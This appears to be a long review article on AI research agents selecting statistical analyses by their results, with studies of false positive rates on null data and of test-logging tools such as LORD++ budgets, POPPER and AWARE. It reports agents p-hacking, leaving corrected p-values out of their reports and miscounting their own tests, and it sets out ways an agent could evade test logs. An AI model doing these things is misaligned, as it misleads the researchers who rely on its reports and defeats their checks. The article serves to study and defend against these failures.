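Another of Biau's models describes an analysis built from p yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include each of several variables. There are 2^p complete analyses, but those that differ in only a few decisions have similar errors, and the width is √(2p/π). Ten decisions give 1,024 analyses and a width of 2.5 standard errors, compared with about 3.2 for 1,024 independent candidates. He also allows a continuous range of analyses, one for every direction in a space of p dimensions. The number of candidates is then infinite, so no test could pass if α were divided by it, but the width is only about 4.4 when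 p = 20.

These models assume that the agent chooses using the same number it reports. If it chooses using a loosely related measure instead, such as model fit, the bias is smaller and is proportional to the correlation between that measure and the error in the reported estimate. A very large search can still produce a substantial bias when that correlation is weak.

In principle, a researcher could subtract the expected bias from the reported estimate. Biau proposes such a correction, but it requires all the candidate analyses, not just the one the agent selected, and the correlations between them. For a family of analyses fixed in advance, the researcher could estimate the correlations from the data and simulate the maximum. When an agent invents analyses as it reads, there is no such family, so the researcher may know that the required correction is smaller than the number of analyses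 suggests, but not how much smaller.

### Why repeated studies can agree on a wrong value

Repeating a study on new data ordinarily exposes a chance finding, but it may not if an agent also repeats the search. Biau analyses this situation, assuming that every candidate would correctly estimate the same quantity if chosen in advance, so any lasting error comes from the search.

In one of his examples, the true value is 0 and each study has 2,981 independent candidates with 100 observations each. The largest estimate averages about 0.354. Its standard deviation across studies is 0.033, compared with 0.100 for an ordinary estimate, because the maximum of many random numbers is more predictable than any one of them. Two studies would therefore report very similar wrong effects, but the chance that they chose the same candidate is only 1 in 2,981.

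The effect is weaker with 20 candidates but still serious. Suppose four independent trials of a useless drug each report the largest of 20 subgroup differences, again with σ = 1 and n = 100. Their average is about 0.187. A reader who assumes the four comparisons were planned in advance would calculate a standard error of 0.05 for this average, which puts it 3.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging more trials makes this worse, because it reduces the random variation without removing the bias. Larger trials don't help the p-value either, because the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate, so each selected result remains about 1.87 standard errors too high on average.

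This kind of agreement occurs only if the searches favour the same direction. If each agent picks the largest difference regardless of sign, two studies of a useless drug point the same way only half the time. Biau shows that agreement can also arise without searching for the maximum. If each study reports the first estimate to cross a fixed threshold, and there are enough candidates, the reported estimates converge on that threshold.

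He suggests comparing which analyses the studies selected as well as the numbers they reported. Four trials that find a similar effect in four different subgroups should arouse suspicion, though this could also happen if the drug helped everyone. Unusually close agreement also hints at selection but doesn't prove it, since precise and honest studies agree closely too. His independent model deliberately simplifies by giving every candidate its own fresh observations. When candidates are correlated, the selected estimates can vary almost as much as ordinary ones while remaining just as biased, so a normal amount of variation between studies doesn't rule out selection.

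### Asking the agent for its own count

All of these corrections depend on information the test log lacks. The agent ran the search, so a researcher might ask it how many analyses it tried. Agents sometimes report the number without being asked. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants, which compared employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked for the most statistically compelling finding the agent could justify. GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, found an effect with p = 0.027, counted 26 specifications it had run, and applied Holm's method, which raised the p-value to 0.70. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its strongest result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence."

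This is better than reporting 0.027 with no warning. But the correction for K analyses works only if the list is fixed before anyone sees the data and contains everything that the agent might have reported. Sol counted what it happened to run on this dataset. A simple example shows why that isn't enough. Suppose an agent tests the 20 subgroups of the trial one at a time, multiplies each new p-value by the number of tests so far, and stops when the result is 0.05 or less. Its count is accurate at every step. If the drug does nothing, its false positive rate is nevertheless

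1 − (1 − 0.05/1)(1 − 0.05/2) ⋯ (1 − 0.05/20) ≈ 0.17.

The agent stops early when it gets a lucky result, so its count of tests is smallest when the correction needs to be largest. The count also depends on what the agent regards as a test. An agent that prints 20 subgroup differences and then tests subgroup 14 could truthfully report either 1 test or 20.

In the restaurant study, Gunsilius and colleagues reran Sol on random subsamples of the restaurants, and it counted between 6 and 194 tests. In 200 placebo runs on the full data, where they shuffled which restaurants were labeled as treated, it counted between 12 and 1,252. The Bonferroni correction raises a p-value of 0.027 to 0.16 for 6 tests and to 1 for 38 or more.

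Sol's list of 26 was also incomplete. Between 25% and 36% of its reruns settled on an analysis that wasn't on it. Across the reruns, the researchers found 129 distinct analyses, and a valid list would have to contain at least those. To guarantee a valid correction, the list must include every analysis that the agent would have chosen on other data, even those it never ran on this data. Although Sol's list was too short for that, correcting for its length still left the finding non-significant. The correction grows with the number of entries, even if the agent ran many of them only as checks and the results are highly correlated. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent to estimate how strongly its choice of this analysis depended on the data, and arrived at a corrected p-value of 0.053, far below 0.70.

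Even a sound correction is useful only if the reader sees it. On 100 simulated datasets from an employment programme with no effects, Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected nearly all of their significant findings. By their own count, they corrected for a median of 312 to 378 tests. The weaker GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its findings. With 312 tests, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.00016, which would presumably have stopped most false findings if the agents had used it to decide what to report. Instead, they never returned the corrected p-value for their single compelling finding. Depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the written reports on significant findings gave the corrected value in the opening, and 31% to 85% opened without any concrete reason to doubt the finding.

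Self-correction can also discard real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues took 49 simulated datasets with a moderate true effect on which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the runs and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 effects, while the correction based on reruns kept 39. The nine effects that only the rerun-based correction kept had uncorrected p-values between 0.003 and 0.02, too large for Holm's first threshold of 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. In three of the runs without a correction, Sol kept findings with p-values in that range, so whether a real effect survived depended partly on whether Sol happened to correct for multiple tests.

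## What a test log charges for and what it misses

An agent's count of its own tests is unreliable, so designers such as Sargsyan have the test tool count them. Because the total is unknown in advance, the tool uses an online method, which determines whether each p-value is significant before the next one arrives.

### An error budget over five tests

The simplest online method is alpha-spending, in which the designer fixes a sequence of thresholds that add up to at most α and the tool uses them in order. In *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) explain that this controls the familywise error rate but makes very few discoveries (rejections of null hypotheses) in a long sequence of tests, because the error budget α only shrinks. Their alternative, LORD++, controls the false discovery rate and returns some of the budget after each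 discovery.

Write W₀ for the starting budget, τ_j for the position of the j-th discovery, and γ₁, γ₂, … for a fixed, decreasing sequence of weights that add up to 1. The threshold for test t is

α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) γ_{t−τ₁} + α Σ_{j≥2} γ_{t−τ_j},

counting only discoveries made before test t. Ramdas and colleagues suggest W₀ = α/2 and the weights

γ_j = 0.0722 log(max(j, 2)) / (j e^{√log j}),

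which begin 0.0500, 0.0109, 0.0093, 0.0077, 0.0065. With α = 0.05, the starting budget is 0.025, and five tests might go as follows:

| Test | Calculation | Threshold | p-value | Discovery? | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 × 0.025 | 0.00125 | 0.3000 | No | 0.0237 |
| 2 | 0.0109 × 0.025 | 0.00027 | 0.0001 | Yes | 0.0485 |
| 3 | 0.0093 × 0.025 + 0.0500 × 0.025 | 0.00148 | 0.0010 | Yes | 0.0970 |
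| 4 | 0.0077 × 0.025 + 0.0109 × 0.025 + 0.0500 × 0.05 | 0.00297 | 0.0100 | No | 0.0940 |
| 5 | 0.0065 × 0.025 + 0.0093 × 0.025 + 0.0109 × 0.05 | 0.00094 | 0.0020 | No | 0.0931 |

Each test subtracts its own threshold from the budget. The first discovery adds 0.025 to the budget, and every later one adds 0.05. Alpha-spending with the same weights would have set the third threshold at 0.00046 and missed the second discovery. The order of the tests also matters, since the p-value of 0.002 fails when tested fifth but would have passed if tested fourth.

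LORD++ can allow more testing after a discovery because the false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false. A true null hypothesis tested at α_t produces a false positive with probability at most α_t, so the expected number of false discoveries is at most the sum of the thresholds. LORD++ keeps that sum, divided by max(R, 1), at or below α, where R is the number of discoveries. The review *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes this rule as never spending more than has been earned. Each discovery after the first raises the denominator by one, so the sum can grow by another α. The first discovery allows a smaller increase because the denominator is 1 both before and after it.

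These rules give an agent a reason to look at the data without logging it. If an agent's first test is unsuccessful, its threshold falls from 0.00125 to 0.00027 for the second. Repeated failures eventually lead to what Ramdas and colleagues call "alpha-death", a budget so low that only an extremely strong effect can pass. An agent that reads the group means and tests only the best-looking one avoids these reductions. The rules also raise the threshold after a discovery, even a false one. A false discovery on the first test makes the second threshold 0.00152 instead of 0.00027, so one badly chosen hypothesis makes the next false positive more likely.

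### A log that code cannot bypass

Sargsyan published this architecture in November 2025 and has since revised it. Its testHypothesis function updates the error budget with every test. The controlling program is written in Haskell, whose compiler rejects programs that break declared rules about what data each function may use. The function that calculates the next threshold receives only the budget, the positions of past discoveries and the number of the current test. A program that used a test's p-value to set that test's threshold would not compile.

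The thresholds follow LORD, an older rule that returns α − W₀ after every discovery. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) shows that LORD++ thresholds are never lower than these. The protection reduces statistical power. In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, the method found 29% of the real effects, while a fixed threshold of 0.05 found 64%.

Sargsyan also wrote a proof of false discovery rate control in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof has four conditions:

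- Each p-value for a true null hypothesis is uniform, so that Pr(P_t ≤ x) = x.
- Each of these p-values is independent of what happened before the test.
- Each threshold depends only on what happened before the test.
- The thresholds stay within the budget.

The program's structure enforces the condition on how thresholds are set, and Sargsyan derives the budget condition from the threshold formula. He assumes uniformity and supports the assumption with an experiment. In 4,000 trials with no real effect, his permutation test rejected 4.9% of the time at the 5% level, while the cross-validated t-test he had used before rejected 37% of the time.

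A case study by Sargsyan shows how much depends on this assumption. Sargsyan tested five proposed improvements to a classifier on a public wine dataset. Three of them had p-values below 0.0001 with the old t-test and passed LORD's thresholds, but with the permutation test their p-values were between 0.13 and 1, and none passed. The tool accounted for every test in both versions, but the p-values from the t-test were wrong.

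Reading the data before choosing a hypothesis breaks the uniformity condition too. If an agent always picks the most extreme of 20 subgroups in a trial of a useless drug, the chance of a false positive at the first LORD++ threshold of 0.00125 is 2.5% instead of 0.125%. This happens on the first test, when the p-value has no earlier results to depend on. The compiler can check that the threshold was not calculated from the p-value, but it can't check the choice of subgroup because the language model makes that choice before it calls the function.

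The strict early thresholds hide the problem at first, since 2.5% is still below the 5% target. Suppose the agent works through a series of useless drugs, reading 20 subgroup differences for each drug but logging only one test. The chance of at least one false discovery, which on null data equals the false discovery rate, passes 5% at the ninth drug and reaches about 9% by the hundredth. If the agent had fixed each subgroup in advance, that chance would be about 0.5% after a hundred drugs.

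Sargsyan's system avoids this by keeping the validation data away from the agent's code and reserving a separate part of them for each hypothesis. With m hypotheses, each test therefore gets only about 1/m of the validation data.

More flexible online methods don't remove the need for valid p-values. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, point out that the guarantee for LORD++ requires independent p-values or a particular kind of positive dependence, which they consider rare in practice. Their methods need only

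Pr(p_t ≤ u | past decisions) ≤ u

for true null hypotheses. This helps with correlated tests, such as a series of tests on stock prices. The p-value for the most extreme of 20 subgroups fails this condition as well, even when there are no past decisions.

### What the agent sees before it registers a hypothesis

The order of entries in a log is informative only if the designer also controls what the agent has seen before each one. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that divides the work between two agents with different access. A design agent proposes a testable consequence of a broad hypothesis, and an execution agent analyses the data and reports a p-value. They repeat this until the combined evidence is strong enough or they reach a limit on the number of tests.

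To combine the evidence, POPPER uses e-values. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It can therefore reach 1/α with probability at most α, so a tool can reject the null hypothesis when e ≥ 1/α. If each e-value is valid given the data used before it, the tool can multiply them and stop at any point without losing this guarantee. POPPER converts each p-value with the formula

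e = κ p^(κ−1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 1/2, a p-value of 1 gives 0.5 and a p-value of 0.0088 gives about 5.3.

In one example, POPPER investigates whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune protein interleukin-2. The first two tests give a combined e-value of 2.67. The third produces no p-value. The fourth has p = 0.00047 and brings the combined e-value to 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1. These totals fit κ = 1/2 only if the failed third attempt counts as p = 1, which halves the combined e-value. A failed attempt therefore apparently reduces the agent's evidence even when it produces no p-value.

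Before proposing a test, the design agent can see table, row and column names, short descriptions, and the earlier proposals with their p-values. It sees no raw data or summary statistics, so it could not pick subgroup 14 from a table of differences. The execution agent has full access to the data and takes up to 14 steps to inspect them, prepare them and choose a statistical test that suits their distribution. But the guarantee assumes that nobody used the new data to choose the hypothesis or the calculation that turns the data into an e-value. The execution agent could break this assumption by excluding records after seeing the group difference, and POPPER's record would still contain one p-value.

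Huang and colleagues measured the false positive rate by shuffling columns so that every hypothesis was false. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the rate was between 8% and 10% on three benchmarks, against a target of 10%, so any selection by the execution agent did little damage there. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, the same design had a rate of 23% on one benchmark and 78% on another. The experiment doesn't show how many of these false positives came from selection. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of the failures that Huang and colleagues classified, at 36%.

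*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which has no stated limit on what an agent may read or compute before it registers a hypothesis. The agent registers each hypothesis with its own estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true, then attaches evidence and revises the estimate. The software accepts the verdict "supported" only if the estimate is 0.8 or above, and "refuted" only if it is 0.2 or below. Nobody can overwrite an entry, and a cryptographic link ties each entry to the previous one. But the agent chooses the probabilities and certifies that its own computations are sound.

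An agent could therefore run a computation, notice a pattern, register the pattern as a hypothesis and attach the same computation as evidence. The registry would show the hypothesis before the evidence. In experiments on crystal structures, no hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent either reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them or failed to test those hypotheses severely. The agent might also have seen supporting results before it registered the hypotheses. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, above the threshold for "supported". A high starting probability can be reasonable, since the earlier hypotheses had evidence behind them, but the same evidence may then count twice.

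The registry can also omit results. In one run with GPT-4.1, an older model, the agent registered three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi don't claim to control a false positive rate. In the main experiments, the agent checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, and those predictions are better evidence for the rules than the order of the registry entries.

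A simpler approach is to record everything. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recommends saving all the outputs of autonomous science agents, the model's responses and every metric. In its sample instruction, the agent must add a new log each session, leave old logs unchanged and describe only the actions it took. These records help a reviewer reconstruct what the agent did, but they don't change the threshold for the test it chose.

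### Correct numbers and selective questions

A company can go further and control the code that produces every number. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons between versions of a product. The language model chooses the procedures and their order, and fixed code calculates the results. A reporting tool issues a report only if every required section is complete and every table and figure traces to the output of an analysis tool.

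Daley and colleagues conclude that such constraints bind only "wherever the agent's output passes through code we control", and they name two places where they don't. One is the agent's library of 97 "skills", written instructions that it loads when they seem relevant. If the agent doesn't load a skill, it doesn't follow those instructions, and no error message appears. The other is a question-and-answer forum, for which the agent drafted replies without a template or any analysis output to cite. A language model that graded these replies found them noticeably less accurate.

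P-hacking can also happen inside the boundary. Some experimenters asked the agent questions such as "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" A four-week experiment contains 22 such periods, and the code can calculate the result for each one correctly. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. Fixed code ensures that the calculation the model requests is done correctly, but the model can still use earlier results to choose what to request.

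Meta responded with an audit of finished sessions. It flags cases where the user asked for, or the agent suggested, hunting through many metrics or periods for a significant result, dropping data once the results were known, or prolonging an experiment whose results someone had already seen. Results can be checked any number of times for debugging, but launch decisions should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment began. Daley and colleagues don't report how many cases the audit catches. It should work best when the experimenter or the agent has put the search into words. In the trial example, the researcher asks only whether the treatment works and the agent proposes one test, so the audit would find nothing to flag.

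### Charging for a chart

A stricter log would count looks at the data as well as tests. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, built such a system, called AWARE, for people who explore data through charts. They argue that someone who notices a difference in a chart and uses it to decide where to look next has drawn a conclusion, even without running a test. AWARE therefore gives charts a default null hypothesis, tests it and counts the result against an error budget similar to the one in LORD++.

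A chart of the whole dataset does not count as a test. A chart with a filter counts as a test of whether the filtered group differs from the whole dataset. Two charts side by side with opposite filters count as one test of the difference between them. This test replaces the default test for the single filtered chart. The user can change any of these hypotheses, or delete one by declaring that the chart was only descriptive.

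Zhao and colleagues illustrate the rules with Eve, a researcher who is exploring census data:

| What Eve displays | Default charge |
|---|---|
| Gender in the whole dataset | None |
| Gender among people earning over $50,000 | One test |
| The same chart beside one for people earning less | One test, replacing the previous one |
| Marital status among people with PhDs | One test |
| Salary among unmarried people with PhDs | One test |
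| Age among high and low earners in that last group | One test, which Eve changes to a comparison of average ages |

Eve explicitly asks for only one test, the comparison of average ages, but four hypotheses remain at the end. If she tested each at the 0.05 level, the tests were independent, and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive would be 18.5%. She might delete the hypotheses about marital status and salary because she sees them as only steps toward the last chart. That would leave two hypotheses and lower the chance to 9.8%. Zhao and colleagues say that she should keep them if they influenced her decision to look at age.

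In the trial, the same rule would treat each subgroup as a filter and count the printed table as 20 tests. That count covers an agent that then reports one of the 20. Under LORD++, though, each row's significance threshold would depend on the order of the rows. With no discoveries, the threshold falls from 0.00125 for the first row to 0.00005 for the last, whereas Bonferroni would give every row 0.0025. The count also does not cover hypotheses that the agent invents after reading the table, such as one that pools the favourable subgroups.

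An agent may also print the table only to check for missing values, an impossible average or a subgroup with only three patients, and then test a hypothesis it had already fixed. In that case the log should count no comparisons for the table. Zhao and colleagues leave the user to decide whether a table involves a comparison, but concede that non-experts find this distinction very hard to understand. An agent would have to judge whether the table influenced its own choice of hypothesis, and it would get a more lenient significance threshold by declaring the table descriptive.

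Charging for every table would penalise careful work. Suppose an agent runs five checks on the data before its first real test, and the log counts each check as a test. If none of the checks counts as a discovery, the LORD++ threshold for the real test falls from 0.00125 to 0.00014. The agent could keep the higher threshold by skipping the checks, but it could then miss an error that makes the p-value meaningless. Meta's agent took ten minutes to trace a strange metric to double counting on days when the experiment versions changed, using queries to find when the inconsistency first appeared. Diagnostic and health checks make up 20% of its users' requests. Charging for each look by the number of bits would discourage checks even more, because the charge for a full table would put significance out of reach.

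An agent that writes code can also avoid charges that are based on displayed output. Raw rows have no filter, so AWARE's rule would let the agent print them without a charge and compare the subgroups in its reasoning text. The agent could also write a script that calculates all 20 differences and prints only the number 14, so that a single displayed number reflects 20 comparisons.

To count tests correctly, the tool would need to know what each output compares. One way is to replace free-form code with a fixed set of commands. The tool could then show pooled outcomes and counts of missing values without counting them as tests, and count any output that separates outcomes by treatment. Meta moved most of its agent's work to commands with fixed arguments, though it did so to reduce errors and delays. Daley and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower interface rules out some analyses, and they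 kept Python for specialised work that the commands don't cover.

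## How often agents choose analyses by how the data look

The gaps in a test log matter only if agents tend to choose their analyses by the results. A simple way to check is to give an agent null data, which contain no real effect. About 5% of its findings should then be significant at the 0.05 level. A much higher rate means that the tests are faulty or that the agent chose its analysis because of how the data looked.

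### A hundred trials of a programme with no effect

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment-support programme. Each trial has 2,000 participants at four sites, and half the participants at each site enter the programme. The data include nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings, food insecurity and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The equations that generate the outcomes do not include the treatment, so every effect is exactly zero.

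According to the prompt, the team needs "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent is invited to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants, and is asked to justify its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding is. A codebook fixes the statistical method as least-squares regression with robust standard errors, but the agent chooses the outcome, follow-up point, participants and any extra control variables. It works in an ordinary coding environment, so it can easily run more regressions.

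| Agent | Usable reports | Significant main finding | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Independent tests that would give the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 97 (98%) | 90 | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88 (88%) | 312 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74 (74%) | 342 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 52 (54%) | 378 | 15 |

The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the number k for which the familywise error rate, 1 − 0.95^k, equals the agent's rate. The test counts come from the reports with a significant main finding.

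The agents that ran more tests reported significant findings less often, so larger searches don't explain why some agents reported more of them. With hundreds of regressions to choose from, Opus presumably had a significant result available in almost every dataset, yet it led with a nonsignificant one in 46% of its reports. When Opus and Sonnet did report a significant finding, they opened more than half of those reports by saying that it failed a correction or looked like chance, compared with 18% for Sol and 1% for Luna.

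In a companion experiment with the same prompt and codebook, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the programs that Luna had saved for its chosen analyses on new datasets with no effects. The programs rejected the null hypothesis in 4.1% to 5.9% of these datasets, about as often as valid tests should, so Luna's 98% comes from the choice of analysis and not from faulty tests.

In the companion experiment, the employment programme did raise employment after 12 months, by 6.2 percentage points in one set of trials and 9.6 points in another, and through employment it also affected working hours, earnings and training. Luna reported a significant finding in every trial. In 12 of the 99 trials with the smaller effect, it chose an outcome that the programme did not affect. It did so in 1 of the 99 trials with the larger effect. So choosing analyses by how the data look, which produces false findings on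 null data, usually leads to a real effect when one exists.

A reader of Luna's report can't tell which kind of trial it came from. Suppose half of all programmes do nothing and the other half have the smaller effect. Luna would report a significant finding almost every time, and about 56% of those findings would concern an outcome the programme didn't affect. A pre-specified test of employment after 12 months would detect the smaller effect 79% of the time, and only about 6% of its significant findings would be false.

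### Placebo versions of published studies

Simulated data might make agents behave unusually, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with data from three published studies. One evaluated a workplace wellness programme. Another tested whether financial information changes how much mothers work, in a sample made up almost entirely of teachers. The third was an online survey about ethical shopping. In the first two, they shuffled the records of who had received the treatment, which removed any real effect but left the rest of the data intact. In the third, they added a column for an information module that no respondent had seen.

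They made 34 datasets from each study and gave them to Luna with almost the same prompt. Luna reported a significant effect in all 34 wellness datasets, 33 of the teacher datasets and 32 of the consumer datasets, or 97% overall. That is practically the same rate as in the simulated trials.

Luna might have memorized the published results, so the researchers removed names and open-text answers, renamed the variables and changed the years. They also searched the logs of 24,542 sessions for the studies' authors and titles and found none. All three studies had preregistration plans, which the researchers withheld because the plans would have restricted the choices they wanted to observe. An agent that received and followed such a plan would have fewer ways to produce a false finding.

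### What the agents did with the minimum-wage data

The rates on null data show that agents select analyses, but not how they do it. Gunsilius and colleagues studied the selection process in detail, using data from Card and Krueger's survey of fast-food restaurants. They prompted for the most statistically compelling finding, which is an explicit request for selection.

On the full data, Luna found that New Jersey's minimum-wage increase had raised employment by 2.97 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger's own regression gave 2.30 workers (p = 0.055). The two analyses are similar, but Luna left out managers and used a different formula for the standard errors, while Card and Krueger added a control for company ownership and kept only the 357 restaurants with complete employment and wage data. Ordinary choices like these can move a p-value across the 0.05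 threshold.

The researchers then ran Luna again on 3,000 random subsamples of 150 restaurants. They divided each run's steps (commands, file edits and messages) into ten equal parts and had other agents label each step's purpose. In the first tenth, 85% of the steps involved inspecting the data, and 94% of the agents inspected it at least once. The remaining 6% spent that tenth setting up their software. Agents ran regressions and read the results in every later part, most often near the middle of the run.

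Nearly all the agents (97.9%) ran an analysis before they wrote any script to a file. They ran these early regressions directly on the command line and saved no script of them. About 23.5% of the agents edited the script for their final analysis after they had begun writing the report. The labels also give a lower bound on how often agents explicitly compared results or settled on one, because the provider returns summaries of the reasoning text and much of the comparing probably happens in the full text.

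To see whether the agents' choices depended on the results, the researchers took the final analysis from each run and changed one decision at a time. For example, if the agent had measured employment by total headcount, they recalculated the p-value with each of the other three common measures. They noted which option would have given the most significant result on that subsample. Significance depended most on the measure of employment and on whether the regression included an indicator for each restaurant chain.

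The agents chose each option at least twice as often when it was the most significant one as when it was not, and in one case 12.6 times as often. Each run received a random subsample of 150 restaurants, so chance determined which option was most significant. The agents' general preferences should be the same on every subsample, so they can't easily explain the pattern.

But the agents did have preferences. Even when another measure was more significant, they measured employment in full-time equivalents without managers 39% of the time, the measure Luna used on the full data. If they had chosen it every time it was the most significant, its ratio would still be only 2.6. The ratio of 12.6 must therefore belong to an option that agents chose in at most 8% of the runs where it wasn't the most significant. A researcher who looked only at rare choices would see the strongest selection but could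 miss selection of the default option, because choosing the default looks like ordinary good practice.

The p-values in the final reports cluster just below 0.05, but a methodological review would not have revealed a problem, because the agents chose among sound analyses. GPT-6.1-Sol read the analyses with the estimates and p-values removed and judged 98.5% of them free of major errors. The figure rose to 99.5% after Claude Opus 5.5 audited those verdicts.

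### When the agent recognises the dataset

Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently from Luna on the same restaurants. Gunsilius and colleagues split the subsamples into two groups: those where a model's original analysis looked at least as good as on the full data, and those where it looked worse. Sonnet chose its original analysis again in 90.2% of the first group and 90.4% of the second, so by this measure its choice did not depend on the results. Luna did so in 12.6% and 7.2%.

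One possible reason is that Sonnet recognised the study. It named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its runs, compared with one of Luna's 3,000 runs and none of Sol's. So the researchers repeated the experiment with neutral variable names, altered scales, and changed years and proper nouns. Sonnet chose its original analysis less consistently, in 77.7% of the favourable subsamples and 77.2% of the others, but its choice still didn't depend on the results. The changes didn't fully disguise the study, since Sonnet still named Card and Krueger in 10.6% of these runs.

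A better explanation is that Sonnet refused the request. In about 97% of the runs, with or without the disguise, it declined to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. The same model reported significant findings in 74% of the null trials, where the prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible" finding without mentioning statistical strength. Perhaps the explicit wording made the problem easier to notice. If so, testing an agent with a blunt request for the best p-value may miss selection that occurs under milder requests.

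Recognition also makes Sonnet's steady choices harder to interpret. An agent that remembers a significant published result might choose the same analysis on every subsample, and the comparison above would show no selection even though the choice depended on the original sample. The experiment does not show that Sonnet did this, and Card and Krueger's own p-value was slightly above 0.05. Still, an unvarying choice on a well-known dataset is weaker evidence that the choice does not depend on the data than the same behaviour on new data would be.

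The problem extends beyond famous papers. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 could recall some historical returns on investment factors without tools. An agent that searches such a series for patterns may already be able to recall the returns that followed.

### When the agent may report that it found nothing

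Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a finding in both of their prompts, so an agent that reported no effect might seem to have failed at its task. Liu tested agents that were free to give a negative answer. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight candidate predictors, and had to decide whether it could build a model that would forecast later returns better than their historical average. It could answer that its model would beat the average, that it would not, or that it had found no predictability. Liu rescaled the series at random to make them harder to recognise, and allowed 40 calls to run code or evaluate a model.

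In 110 of the samples, no predictor had any relation to returns. GPT-6.1 Sol still reported that its model would win in 16% of them, Opus 5.5 in 34%, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in 35%, and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. For comparison, Liu tested the eight predictors and the past year's average return on the same samples, using a conventional procedure with Holm's correction. This procedure rejected the null hypothesis in 8% of them.

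Sol reported a false finding in 88% of the employment trials but in only 16% of Liu's null samples. For Opus, the rates were 54% and 34%. The tasks differ in many ways, so the option of reporting nothing may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to treat 88%, or any single number, as Sol's false positive rate, since the rate depends on the prompt and the data as well as the model.

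Liu's false positives are also harder to interpret. The prompt sets no significance level, so an agent may report a false success because it chose the best-looking predictor without a correction, or because it accepted weak evidence. Liu checked 80 of the null samples and found that the best of the eight predictors would have been significant on its own, without a correction, in 51% of them. The false positive rates in those samples were 16% for Sol and 36% to 42% for the other three agents. Those three agents' rates are closer to what an analyst would get by testing all eight predictors without a correction than to what the conventional procedure would give, though similar rates don't prove that the agents reasoned this way.

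Liu then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had evaluated. The table compares results with and without this sentence. Liu reran Sol and Terra without it in case the provider had changed the models, so their rates differ slightly from those above. "Detection" refers to 80 samples in which one predictor explains 1% of the variance in returns.

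| Procedure | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Detection, no rule | Detection, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Conventional test | – | 8% | – | 56% |

The sentence telling agents to account for the search nearly eliminated false positives, but Sol and Terra also stopped finding most of the real predictors. Liu calculates that a conventional test strict enough to make only 1% false positives would still detect about 25% of the real predictors. The instruction can therefore make an agent cautious without making it good at judging evidence. Liu also compared agents that did not receive the instruction with a conventional test relaxed to make as many false positives as each agent. None of the three commercial agents detected clearly more than the test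 did, and Qwen3-32B detected far less. The simulated data contained at most one predictor with a simple linear effect, which the test examines directly, so the ability to build more complex models could hardly help an agent.

An agent's verdict can also change between runs on the same data. Liu ran each commercial agent three times on each of 20 null samples, and all three verdicts agreed in 70% to 85% of the samples, depending on the agent. One run on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how an agent selects analyses.

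### Opinions in the prompt

An agent may look for a particular conclusion as well as for a small p-value. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data but opposing opinions. One question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Twenty agents received a short pro-immigration statement, twenty received an anti-immigration one, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, saw the results of earlier rounds, and then chose one of its 100 models to report.

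The reports tended to match the assigned opinions. The agents estimated how much welfare support changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants, and the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, the groups still differed by 0.8 points. The records of the ten rounds show that the groups obtained nearly the same results in the first round. Their estimates then drifted apart as each group used earlier results to decide what to try next, and the gap widened again when the agents picked the model to report. A correction for the 100 fitted models would cover only the final choice, not the earlier drift.

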